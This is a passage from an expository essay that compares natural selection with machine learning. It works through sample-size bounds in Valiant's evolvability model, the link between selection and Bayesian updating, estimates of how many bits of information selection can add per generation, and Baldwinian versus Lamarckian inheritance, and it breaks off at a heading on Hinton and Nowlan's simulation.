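A mutant that is no better than its parent may outscore it by luck. Take the parent's true performance as the benchmark and suppose the mutant is exactly as good. Each of its s experiences contributes +1 or −1 to its score. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average ends up at least t too high is at most e^(−st²/2). This is no more than δ if s is at least 2 ln(1/δ)/t². For t = 0.01 and a failure chance of 1 percent,

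s = 2 × 4.605 / 0.0001 ≈ 92,000.

The inequality somewhat overestimates the number of experiences needed, and the normal approximation gives about 54,000. But the number needed does grow in proportion to 1/t². When performance is near zero, the average of s such values has a standard error of 1/√s, so even with 10,000 experiences, chance typically shifts the average by about 0.01.

In practice the parent has to be measured too. If parent and mutant have separate experiences, each needs about 184,000. Testing many mutants requires a smaller chance of failure in each test, but the number of experiences needed grows only logarithmically as that chance shrinks. Lowering the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the number of experiences by 2.5.

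### The bound for monotone conjunctions

Valiant's proof that monotone conjunctions are evolvable under uniform inputs allows on the order of (n/ε)^6 experiences per test, n² mutants per generation and n log(n/ε) generations. With ten conditions and ε = 0.1, n/ε is 100. Setting all constants to one and using natural logarithms gives:

- experiences per test: 100^6 = 10^12
- mutants per generation: 10² = 100
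- generations: 10 × ln 100 ≈ 46
- total: 10^12 × 100 × 46 ≈ 4.6 × 10^15 experiences

Diochnos and Turán describe (n/ε)^6 as the total sample size, but in Valiant's definition every mutant gets that many experiences.

Much of this number comes from a convenient choice in the proof. The tolerance t is about (ε/n)²/2, or 1/20,000 here. Valiant sets the number of experiences to 1/t³, although Hoeffding's inequality requires only 1/t² times a logarithm. The extra factor reduces the chance of misjudging a mutant to at most e^(−(n/ε)²), or e^(−10,000), which is small enough to cover every test for all n and ε. Allowing a 5 percent chance of any error in the 4,600 tests would require about 9 × 10^9 experiences per test, roughly a hundred times fewer.

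### A learner that sees the examples

The PAC algorithm that strikes out contradicted variables needs far less. A performance of 0.9 corresponds to an error of 0.05. A hypothesis with a larger error than that agrees with m random examples with a probability below 0.95^m, which is less than e^(−0.05m). There are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 nonempty monotone conjunctions on ten variables, so the chance that any bad one survives is less than 1,023 × e^(−0.05m). For 90 percent confidence this must be at most 0.1, which gives

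m = 20 × ln(1,023/0.1) = 20 × 9.23 ≈ 185.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) uses the same formula for this algorithm in an experiment. With 100 conditions, an error of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 7,232 examples.

The figure of 185 is an upper bound that holds for every distribution. Under uniform inputs, if the target is x1x2x3, each example has a 1/16 chance of eliminating a given wrong variable. After 66 examples, the chance that any of the seven wrong variables remains is below 10 percent, so the learner has probably found the exact rule.

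### Tighter bounds for the same process

The bounds of 4.6 × 10^15 and 185 experiences differ by a factor of about 25 trillion. Both are upper bounds, meaning that these numbers of experiences are proven to be enough but may be more than necessary. We therefore cannot infer with certainty from their ratio how the number of experiences evolution actually needs compares with the number a PAC learner needs.

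Later work on the same mutations shows that the first bound was loose. Diochnos and Turán limit genomes to a shorter length of q literals, which is 5 in this example. When the target is also short, any real difference between neighbouring genomes is at least 2^(1−2q), and they use half of that, 1/1,024, as the tolerance. The number of experiences per test then grows as (1/ε)^4 instead of (n/ε)^6, ignoring logarithmic factors.

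*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* gives explicit settings for this version. Each score has to be within t of its true value, except with probability δ/(6q²n), which is 1 in 15,000 here. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

s = 2 × ln(30,000) × 1,024² ≈ 21.6 million.

A genome has at most 35 neighbours, counting itself, and a lineage that starts from a short genome needs at most ten generations. The total is about 7.6 billion experiences. These settings are slightly too lax, because if the parent's and mutant's scores can each be off by t, the measured gain can be zero when the true gain is 2t. Halving the permitted error quadruples the total to about 30 billion, which is still 150,000 times smaller than the figure from Valiant's proof.

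The difference between the two analyses grows with the number of conditions. For 20,000 conditions and the same accuracy, Valiant's formula gives about 6 × 10^45 experiences, while the tighter formula, with the stricter error limit, gives about 1.5 × 10^14. The biology is the same in both cases, so the first number is not evidence that evolution is too slow to explain gene regulation.

Diochnos's formulas for inputs where every condition is on with the same probability p show how strongly the cost depends on the environment. For a performance of 0.9, 100 conditions and a short starting genome, they give:

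| p | Longest genome needed | Generations, at most | Tolerance t | 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 literals | 6 | 0.0018 | 310,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 literals | 15 | 0.00098 | 1.0 million |
| 0.9 | 33 literals | 99 | 0.00011 | 79 million |

If conditions are usually on, a conjunction needs many literals before it is mostly false, and one literal more or less changes few of its answers. The effects that selection has to detect are therefore much smaller. (The limit for p = 0.5 is 15 generations instead of ten because Diochnos uses one general bound for all values of p.)

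A real lineage may need fewer experiences than any of these bounds. Swapping one literal in a five-literal conjunction changes the answer on just one input in 32, so comparing a parent with a mutant of that length takes only about a thirtieth of the sample if both meet the same situations. Easy targets also take fewer experiences. In the worked example with the target x1x2x3, the last step raised performance from 7/8 to 1. The formula that gave 92,000 gives only about 2,400 experiences for telling a gain of 1/8 from no gain with a threshold halfway between them.

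Simulations could in principle show the typical cost, but most of Fidalgo and Ye's runs with large conjunctions were too easy to do so.

### Where the gap comes from

Selection receives only averages, and it is tempting to blame the whole gap on that. A learner that also receives only correlations with the target suggests otherwise. Under uniform inputs it can proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the average label. This is −0.875 for a target of four literals and at most −0.9375 for a longer one. If the estimate is below −0.906, always answer no, which already gives a performance above 0.9.
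2. Otherwise, estimate the correlation of each condition with the label. It is at least 1/8 for a condition in the target and 0 for any other, so keep those above 1/16.

The first step has the smallest margin, 1/32. For eleven estimates, with a 10 percent chance that any of them fails, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2 × ln(110) × 32² ≈ 9,600 examples. The learner can use the same examples for all eleven estimates.

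So a learner restricted to correlations can learn from about 50 times as many examples as the PAC bound. The rest of the gap between 9,600 and 30 billion arises because this particular evolutionary process tests hundreds of whole genomes, uses separate examples for each test and has to detect differences much smaller than 1/32. Feldman's theorem can convert the correlational learner into an evolutionary process, but in his construction each query changes the genome's responses only slightly, so much of the saving is lost.

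A proof that evolution needs many experiences has to hold for every mutation procedure. None of these calculations does that for monotone conjunctions, but Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues proved such a result for monotone DNFs. For their hard targets, the number of generations times the number of genomes tested per generation times 1/t² has to grow faster than any polynomial in n, where t is the largest error allowed in each measurement of performance. Apart from a logarithmic factor, that product is the total number of experiences. A larger population therefore cannot make up for too few generations, or the reverse, if both stay polynomial.

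### Experiences, individuals and generations

A population can accumulate 30 billion experiences in a few generations, because organisms have their experiences in parallel and each can have many in one life. Suppose a cell meets 1,000 independent situations before it divides. With the stricter error limit, testing one genome takes about 86 million experiences, or 86,000 cells. Testing 35 genomes at once takes about 3 million cells, and the whole process takes ten generations.

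The same calculation with Valiant's bound gives a population of 10^11 for 46 generations. That is conceivable for bacteria but not for large animals. Long-lived animals have more experiences each, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only to independent experiences, and these may be far from independent. A thousand dry days in one drought provide much less evidence about a gene's value than a thousand days in different years.

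Sharing a sample among genomes reduces the number of experiences a computer needs, but not the number organisms need. Kanade and colleagues evaluate the parent and all its mutants on one sample, and note that separate samples would not change their results. With a shared sample, a program can store a situation once and compute every genome's response to it, whereas in a population, carriers of each genome still have to live through it.

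In the theorem on moving targets by Kanade and colleagues, where some mutant is always better by at least 1/b, the number of generations grows in proportion to b, but the number of experiences per test grows roughly as b². Halving the guaranteed gain thus doubles the number of generations, roughly quadruples the population and multiplies the total number of experiences by about eight. In the earlier example with b = 100, the total is about 3 × 10^12.

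A population can also try fewer mutants in each generation and take more generations. In the simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) algorithm, one parent produces one randomly altered offspring at a time. Diochnos proves in *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* that this algorithm's basic way of mutating also evolves monotone conjunctions efficiently when p is 1/2 or at most 1/3. Efficient evolution therefore does not require a hand-picked list of additions, deletions and swaps.

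### Tolerance and genetic drift

In population genetics, random drift outweighs selection when fitness differences are much smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective population size. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that drifts as much as the real one. It is often far below the number of living individuals, for instance because a few parents produce most of the offspring.

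This seems to conflict with Hoeffding's inequality. A population of 10,000 can respond to differences near 1/10,000, whereas 10,000 experiences resolve differences of only about 1/100. The explanation is that selection in a real population does not have to decide in one generation. Suppose that two variants are equally common and one leaves a fraction a more offspring. Over T generations, selection raises its share by about aT/4, while drift typically moves the share by about √(T/N)/2 in either direction. Selection outweighs drift once

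N × T > 4/a².

This is the 1/t² rule again, with lives in place of experiences. If a is 0.01, the rule requires about 40,000 lives, which a population of 1,000 accumulates in 40 generations. But drift alone eliminates one of the variants after roughly N generations, so N × T cannot grow far beyond N². Substituting N² for N × T in the inequality shows that a must be at least of order 1/N, which is the geneticists' rule.

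The parallel is loose. Tolerance refers to performance, while drift refers to relative numbers of offspring, and Valiant's model doesn't specify how to convert one into the other. If a protein matters little to survival, a gain of 0.01 in performance may change fitness by a millionth. The noise also differs, because longer lives with more experiences make scores more accurate but don't eliminate drift. Drift would remain even if every organism's fitness were known exactly, since accidents and the random transmission of genes also affect who leaves descendants.

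Drift also has no sharp threshold. Under the standard formula for a population of N individuals, each with one copy of every gene, a new mutation with an advantage of 1/(10N) is 1.1 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. The factor is 2.3 for an advantage of 1/N and 20 for an advantage of 10/N. Even a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading through a large population, because its first few carriers may die without offspring. In Valiant's model, by contrast, some beneficial mutant always takes over if the sample reveals one, so his generation counts leave out the repeated appearances that a beneficial mutation may need before it spreads.

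The mutation procedure sets the tolerance in advance but does not control population size, so the guarantees hold only if the population is large enough. Valiant suggests that a temporarily small population could even be useful. With few experiences, harmful mutations can appear neutral or beneficial, so a lineage could return to a simpler genome from which a new stage of evolution can start.

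## Selection as Bayesian updating, and the information it adds per generation

Valiant's model describes a single lineage and the number of experiences it needs. Another way to compare selection with learning is to track the frequencies of all the types in a population. A generation of selection then has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. This approach also lets us measure in bits how much information selection adds, although published estimates of the maximum range from less than one bit per generation to hundreds.

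### One generation as one update

The discrete replicator equation describes selection without mutation in a population so large that chance plays no part. If type i has frequency x_i and fitness w_i, its frequency in the next generation is

x_i′ = x_i w_i / w̄,

where w̄ is the mean fitness of the population. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H_i after some evidence E:

P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) P(E | H_i) / P(E).

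A type's frequency corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness to the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Mean fitness corresponds to P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found this correspondence.

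Suppose that a population contains three types:

| Type | Frequency | Fitness | Frequency × fitness | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The products add up to the mean fitness, 1.5, and dividing each product by it gives the last column. A doctor would get the same numbers for three diseases with prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after observing a symptom that they cause with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Fitnesses of 2 and 4 cannot be probabilities, but only the ratios between fitnesses affect the result. In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt and colleagues (2025) write fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends on the environment, and dividing by the mean fitness cancels that factor.

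The usual measure of the information gained in an update is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ x_i′ log2(x_i′/x_i). Here it is −0.273 + 0.111 + 0.377, or about 0.2 bits. This measures how far the frequencies moved, not how certain the outcome has become. Selection favoured the rare types in this example, so the population became more mixed and its entropy rose from 1.16 to 1.53 bits.

Harper and Shalizi both treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. An organism's fitness may depend on how common the other types are, as when predators learn to hunt the most common type. But in ordinary Bayesian updating, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how plausible the other hypotheses are.

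### What the identity leaves out

In Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Likewise, selection alone cannot increase a type that nobody carries. Mutation can introduce one, but the equation for selection with mutation does not have the form of a Bayesian update. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) credits this result to *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017). The equation corresponds instead to the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, in which the thing being inferred may change between observations.

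The identity also ignores drift. Suppose the population has only ten members, seven of type A, two of B and one of C, and the next ten are drawn at random according to the new frequencies. Type C then disappears about 4.5 percent of the time, although it is the fittest, whereas an exact Bayesian calculation never discards a hypothesis that fits the evidence well.

The omission of computation matters more for a comparison with learning. There are about 10^15 parity functions of 50 conditions, and a learner that could store a probability for each would quickly find the right one with Bayes' rule. A population could do the same only if it had at least one carrier of every parity from the start. The replicator equation does not conflict with the theorem that selection cannot learn parity, because the equation assumes that the right type is already present.

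The identity alone predicts nothing about organisms. The fitnesses have to be supplied, and the replicator equation then gives the new frequencies without Bayes' rule. But the identity does let biologists use the tools of information theory. Harper used the KL divergence to characterise when a mixture of types is evolutionarily stable, meaning that nearby mixtures return to it. When a mixture is stable, the divergence between it and the current population shrinks in every generation.

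### Multiplicative weights and the Price equation

Sexual reproduction breaks up genotypes every generation, so one can also follow the frequencies of alleles, the alternative versions of a gene. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Erick Chastain and co-authors, 2014) describes each gene as a player in a game, with its alleles as the possible moves and the fitness of the whole organism as the shared payoff. When selection is weak, each gene follows the multiplicative weights algorithm, in which a learner multiplies each option's weight by a factor that grows with its recent payoff. For example, if half the population carries an allele, and carriers have an average fitness of 1.02 while everyone else averages 0.98, the allele's share rises to 0.51 in the next generation.

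Computer scientists value multiplicative weights because it guarantees that, in the long run, the learner does almost as well on average as the best single option would have done against the same sequence of payoffs. But a gene's payoffs depend on the other genes, which are changing too, so the guarantee does not imply that the population finds a good combination. Reshef Meir and David Parkes replied in 2015 that the match between allele frequencies and the algorithm holds for selection of any strength. They also found that one of the original assumptions, that the alleles of different genes remain statistically independent, is inconsistent with the dynamics. They concluded that the match implies nothing about the population beyond what already follows from its convergence, which makes it mostly a redescription, though an exact one.

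The Price equation, which holds for any change in an average, is a redescription too. Frank also uses it to sort algorithms by where they get information about the slope and curvature of performance. Natural selection gets this information from many variants that exist at the same time, and Newton's method gets it from derivatives at one point. Adam, a common method for training neural networks, gets it from the sequence of points it has recently visited. The classification is useful, but it does not rank the methods.

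When the Price equation is applied to fitness itself, selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the example with three types, this increase is 0.85/1.5, or 0.57, which takes the mean from 1.5 to 2.07. Predicting the following generation requires the new variance, 1.53, which the equation does not supply. Iacovacci adds a term for mutation and interprets it causally, treating each mutation as a natural experiment in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring is the treated subject. If 1 percent of type C's offspring mutate into type A, this term lowers the next mean by 0.008. The causal reading requires that mutations arise independently of their effects on fitness and that one organism's mutation does not alter another's fitness. These assumptions about organisms are testable and are not part of the Price equation itself.

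### Haldane's cost of selection

In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane tried to work out how fast selection can go. He considered a population whose environment suddenly changes, so that a rare, previously harmful allele becomes beneficial. As this allele spreads, carriers of the old one die in greater numbers. Haldane added up these selective deaths over all the generations it took the new allele to replace the old one.

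For organisms with one copy of each gene and a favored allele that starts at frequency p0, the total number of deaths selection needs is about −ln p0 times the population size. With p0 = 1/10,000, that is about nine times the population size. As long as selection is fairly weak, its strength makes little difference to the total, because halving the old allele's disadvantage halves the deaths in each generation but doubles the number of generations.

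Replacing a gene takes more deaths in organisms with two copies of each gene, because carriers of one old and one new allele may be only partly better off. Haldane estimated that the deaths usually total 10 to 100 times the population, and took 30 times as representative. If selective deaths keep survival about 10 percent below that of the best genotype, the species can replace one gene every 300 generations. Two species that differ in 1,000 genes would then need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane thought this agreed well with the fossil record of mammals, but wrote that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

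Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report the mathematician William Feller's objection that Haldane had neglected how population size changes during the process, and that the true cost may be much lower.

### Converting deaths into bits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) used Haldane's cost to calculate a rate of information gain. He defined the information in a genotype as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Under drift alone, a type's chance of taking over a population equals its present frequency. Type C in the example starts at a frequency of 0.1, so its takeover by selection counts as log2 10, or 3.3 bits.

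Type C's frequency grows by a factor of 4/1.5 in the first generation, which is 1.4 bits, and by 4/2.07 in the second, which is 0.95 bits. As its frequency eventually rises from 0.1 to 1, the base-2 logarithms of these factors add up to 3.3 bits. Each factor is the ratio of the best type's fitness to the mean, which geneticists also use to measure the load, the loss of fitness due to inferior genotypes. If the load is defined as the natural logarithm of this ratio, it is the same quantity as the information gained, and dividing it by ln 2 gives the gain per generation in bits.

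Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, estimated the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation, or on the order of 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. The estimate relies on Haldane's rate of one gene replacement per 300 generations and on a hypothesis that mutation rates and dominance evolve to minimise the total load. It implies about 86 bits per gene replaced, whereas specifying one of four nucleotides takes only two. At one generation a year, 500 million years allow about 1.7 million replacements. If each changed one nucleotide, they would specify about 3.3 million bits of DNA sequence, around one-fortieth of the total implied by Kimura's rate.

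Robert Worden proposed a similar speed limit in 1995, but on the growth of useful design information expressed in an organism's phenotype. Worden (2022), in a postscript to *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, explains that the limit applies only to long-term averages. If a mole's ancestors lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, while the other genes for eyes survived, descendants could regain eyes in a few generations. The information in the phenotype would then briefly rise much faster than the limit allows.

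Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has removed seven eighths of the possibilities, which provides three bits of information. For mammals, Yudkowsky assumed about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection. But *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* on the Alignment Forum notes that this reasoning seems to disagree with a computer simulation, and suggests that Worden may have imposed additional conditions.

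### Recombination and truncation selection

In his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay compared asexual and sexual populations in a simple model. Each genome has G positions, or loci, and fitness is the number of loci that carry the good allele. In every generation, the less fit half of the offspring die, which is a form of truncation selection. MacKay found that an asexual population gains about one bit per generation, while a sexual one can gain on the order of √G bits.

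A calculation for G = 10,000 shows where the difference comes from. Random genomes have 5,000 good alleles on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a million asexual organisms with random genomes reproduce without mutation. In each generation, the worse half dies and the better half doubles. After 20 generations, only descendants of the best original organism remain, each with about 5,240 good alleles. Roughly one random genome in a million is that good, so selection has gained about 20 bits in 20 generations. Any further gain requires mutations.

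With sex, the survivors of the first round have about 40 more good alleles than the average before selection. Recombination shuffles their alleles into new genomes, so the offspring keep this gain on average but vary almost as widely as before, and the next round of selection can add a similar gain. The good alleles spread to the whole population at all 10,000 loci in about 200 generations, a gain of 50 bits per generation for the same number of deaths. This assumes that each good allele starts in half the population, that recombination fully removes the correlations between loci that selection creates, and that drift eliminates none of the good alleles.

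Haldane's formula gives a very different answer for this case: only one locus should be able to change per generation. Raising an allele from a frequency of one half to fixation requires a total selection intensity of −ln(1/2), or 0.69, and killing half the offspring provides exactly that much. Haldane concluded that selecting on several genes together would not reduce the deaths required, but he argued from clonal bacteria. If each of three useful mutations is in one bacterium in 10,000, one in 10^12 has all three, and −ln(10^−12) is three times −ln(10^−4), so the deaths are the same whether the mutations spread together or in turn. Sexual populations avoid this limit because one death can remove bad alleles at thousands of loci, and recombination brings together the good ones that survive.

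Part of the discrepancy also comes from Haldane's method comparing the population's average fitness with that of the best possible genome. If every good allele independently raised fitness by 1.6 percent, the population would gain the same 40 good alleles in the first generation, and a genome with all 10,000 would have about 10^34 times the average fitness. But no such genome exists at the start, so no organism has to produce that many offspring. The fittest of a million organisms would still need about 35 times the average number. Truncation selection achieves the same gain without any organism needing more than twice the average. Selection in nature is rarely as sharp as truncation, so 50 bits per generation is optimistic even for this model.

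### A general bound

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a bound that covers both kinds of population. They define information by comparing the outcomes that selection makes likely with those likely under drift and mutation alone. A site holds up to two bits if replicate populations under the same conditions would all evolve the same nucleotide there, and none if they would end up with random nucleotides.

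Their measure of cost, C, is the KL divergence between the parents that selection favours and a random sample of the population. For the three types in the first example, C is the same 0.2 bits as before. The information in the population can grow by at most

k × N × C

bits per generation, where C is averaged over the states the population may be in. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

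The factor N explains why this limit is so much higher than Kimura's and Worden's. Suppose one organism in a population of 100 carries a new allele. If only its carrier can reproduce, the allele takes over at once. Selection then gains log2 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, which is one bit per unit of cost, as in the older theories. Weak selection gains much less in total, because it only slightly improves the allele's odds of taking over, but it can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Much of the cost of strong selection goes toward making the allele spread quickly, which does not affect which allele eventually takes over.

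The older accounting is stricter than necessary, even for very large populations. The costs by the new measure total only 0.77 over the generations type C takes to replace A and B, compared with a load of 3.3 for the same 3.3 bits.

For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population size of 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, which allows at most 600 bits per generation. Selection could then fill a tenth of the genome's storage, or 6 × 10^8 bits, in a million generations. They state that C = 0.03 corresponds to a variance in relative fitness of 0.018, but their formula for weak selection gives a C of only 0.013 for that variance, so the process would take about 2.3 million generations. Both estimates assume that selection adds information as fast as the bound allows, which they consider unlikely. Some of the selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing environments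 may have reversed earlier gains. Linkage between genes also hinders selection, and in their simulations, populations without recombination maintained less information than populations with it at the same cost of selection.

Valiant's limits still apply alongside this bound. The bound restricts how strongly selection can influence which genomes a population ends up with, but it doesn't determine whether a path of beneficial mutations leads to a good one. For example, a parity of 50 conditions takes only 50 bits to specify, but selection still cannot learn it efficiently.

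### Counting the information in a genome

A simpler method counts the DNA sites where most mutations are harmful and assigns two bits to each. About 7 percent of the human genome is under selection of this kind, which gives 49 megabytes. Peck and Waxman (2025) show in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that this method can fail badly when genes interact.

Their example is the NK model, in which the strength of interactions between sites can vary. A population starts with a random genome and accepts beneficial mutations until every single change would be harmful. If sites do not interact, the population always reaches the best genome, after changing about three quarters of the sites. If every site affects every other, a genome of 5 million sites gets stuck at a local peak after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Selection then resists a change at every site,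 so the counting method gives 10 million bits, although selection has shaped almost none of the sequence. Hledík and colleagues' definition avoids this overcount because replicate populations with different random starting genomes would end at different peaks.

Peck and Waxman propose to measure how much the theory of natural selection reduces uncertainty about an organism for someone who knows the fitness of every possible type. They can also apply this measure to phenotypes, which may be easier to observe than the effects of individual sites. The limits on bits per generation differ partly because they apply to different quantities: the improbability of a takeover, the design of a phenotype, the number of good alleles, or the divergence from neutral evolution.

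### Selection against a Bayesian learner

*Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared selection with an actual Bayesian learner. It used the Moran model, in which one organism reproduces and another dies at each step, so the population size stays constant. Fitter types are more likely to reproduce, but deaths are random. The task in the main experiment, which used 1,000 organisms, was to find out whether type A had twice or half the fitness of type B.

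The population's "confidence" in A was the proportion of A in it, which started at one half. The Bayesian learner kept a probability that A was fitter. At each step it chose the most informative mixture of A and B, ran one step of the Moran model from that mixture, and updated its probability by Bayes' rule. Over 12,000 trials, the learner's average confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, whereas the population's took about 10,000. The learner's confidence also varied much more between trials.

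The hundredfold difference depends heavily on this measure of confidence. Near an even split, a step adds one A with probability 1/3 and removes one with probability 1/6 if A is fitter, and these probabilities are reversed if B is fitter. Each net gain of one A therefore doubles the odds that A is fitter. After 100 steps the population has typically gained about 17, so a Bayesian observer would put the odds above 100,000 to 1, while A's share has risen only to about 52 percent. Both measures are based on the same evidence, but A's share rises more slowly because it can grow only as fast as organisms reproduce.

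Miller-Dickson and colleagues also compared how often each method picked the wrong type, counting the population's majority type as its choice. On this measure, the population did about as well as a Bayesian learner that updated on the same births and deaths, and better than one that chose its mixtures at random. The learner that chose the most informative mixtures still did best, but it could reset the population at every step and was given the two possible fitness ratios, 2 and 1/2, in advance.

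Unlike the learner, the population was also replacing the worse type as it went. Ten thousand steps are only about ten generations for 1,000 organisms, and by the end nearly all of them are type A. Miller-Dickson and colleagues suggest that the slower, steadier response may protect a population from converging too soon on the wrong type. They tested only constant environments, so it is still unknown whether the slower response helps when conditions change.

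## What parents pass on: inheritance without Lamarck

In the models so far, an organism responds the same way from birth to death. But many animals learn, largely by changing the strengths of their synapses, the connections between neurons. These changes disappear when the animal dies, whereas its genes survive in its offspring.

In Valiant's model, too, experiences affect the next genome only through each mutant's average score, which limits selection to correlational queries. The mutation procedure lists the possible mutants before any of them has had an experience. If two sets of experiences give every mutant the same score, they also give the same odds for the next genome, even if they contain entirely different situations. Valiant dismissed an earlier evolutionary algorithm for conjunctions as unrealistic because its steps could also depend on how many bits of an input differed from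 the current hypothesis.

Valiant justified the restriction to average scores by pointing to the complexity of the path from genotype to phenotype. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had described the difficulty more precisely in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). To write an acquired trait into its genes, an organism would have to work backwards through development and learning, which are partly random, to find the genes that would have produced the trait.

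### Darwinian, Baldwinian and Lamarckian schemes

The inheritance of acquired traits is called Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) recounts how the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that evolution does not need it. Organisms that can learn a useful behaviour survive and reproduce more often, so selection can favour genes that make the behaviour easier to learn. In a stable environment, the behaviour may eventually become innate without any organism inheriting what its parents learned.

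Computer experiments separate the possibilities by what they copy to offspring. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, use these definitions:

| Scheme | Learning during life | Fitness depends on | Offspring inherit, with mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | None | Innate performance | The parent's genome |
| Baldwinian | Yes | Performance with learning | The parent's genome as it was before learning |
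| Lamarckian | Yes | Performance with learning | The parent's state after learning |

"Darwinian" has a narrow meaning here. Biologists would call the Baldwinian scheme Darwinian too, since inheritance in it is non-Lamarckian.

Suppose a genome is a single number, currently 0, and the best value is 10. Learning closes half of the remaining distance. Under the Darwinian scheme, the organism doesn't learn, so its error is 10, and its offspring start near 0. Under the Baldwinian scheme, the organism learns to reach 5, which reduces its error to 5, but its offspring still start near 0. Under the Lamarckian scheme, the offspring start near 5 and their own offspring start near 7.5, even without selection.

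The example also shows how learning can slow evolution down. A mutation that changes the inherited number from 0 to 1 reduces the error by 1 without learning, but by only 0.5 with it. If learning closed the whole distance, the mutation would give no advantage. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved the starting weights of networks that recognised digits. According to Fernando and colleagues, too much learning slowed evolution for this reason, while too little left the fitness landscape too rough. Evolution went faster when the amount of learning varied at random, because there were always some networks with too little time to make up for a poor start.

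Fernando and colleagues compared all three schemes on a simulated running animal that lived for ten short episodes. In one task, the target speed rose slightly with each episode. The Lamarckian scheme did best, followed by the Baldwinian and then the Darwinian. In the other task, the animal had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. Lamarckian lineages got stuck running only backwards, while Baldwinian ones evolved to learn either direction quickly. Fernando and colleagues concluded that Baldwinian evolution is better when tasks are varied or change fast, and Lamarckian evolution when they are similar.

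The evidence for this is thin, since the second task had only five runs in total. The schemes also differed in more than inheritance. Baldwinian networks returned to their inherited weights before each episode, while Lamarckian networks carried their learning from one episode into the next. That difference alone could explain why the Lamarckian networks failed when the direction kept reversing.

Learning persisted in these experiments instead of giving way to instinct, and Baldwinian lineages evolved high learning rates, because no fixed behaviour could succeed in both directions. In a separate experiment, each network had to fit one randomly chosen sine wave from ten points. The evolved networks already produced a sine wave before learning, and adjusted it to the right one in five steps of gradient descent.

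### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Hinton and Nowlan wanted to show that learning could help evolution find something it would otherwise almost never find. Their organisms had 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in a neural network. The allele 1 created the connection, 0 left it out, and ? left it to learning. Of the 2^20 (about a million) possible networks, only the one with all 20 connections brought any benefit, so a network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none.

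The population had 1,000 organisms, and on average a quarter of their alleles were 1, a quarter were 0 and half were ?. Each organism had up to 1,000 trials. In each trial it set its ? connections at random, and it stopped if it found the right network. Its fitness was 1 plus 19 times the fraction of its trials left unused. Offspring combined the alleles of two parents, and each ? was passed on as a ?, so they inherited nothing their parents had learned.

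A single 0 makes success impossible, so fitness stays at 1. For a genome with no 0s, the formula gives these expected values:

| Number of ? alleles | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Learning thus replaces an isolated peak with a slope, so selection can favour a genome that is only partly right. Houghton (2024), summarising the simulation in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the 0 alleles disappeared within about 20 generations, leaving about 55 percent 1s and 45 percent ?s. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, which is what the formula predicts for a genome with nine ?s and no 0s.

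Hinton and Nowlan explained the surviving ?s by weak selection, since an organism with only a few of them soon guesses the answer. Selection is weak for the last few ?s, but going from nine to eight would raise expected fitness from 11.6 to 15.2. A more likely explanation is that the simulation had no mutation. Only about three of the 1,000 starting genomes contain no 0, so most of the later population probably descended from the first few successful organisms. At any position where all of those organisms had a ?, there was no 1 for selection to favour.

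### Criticism of the simulation

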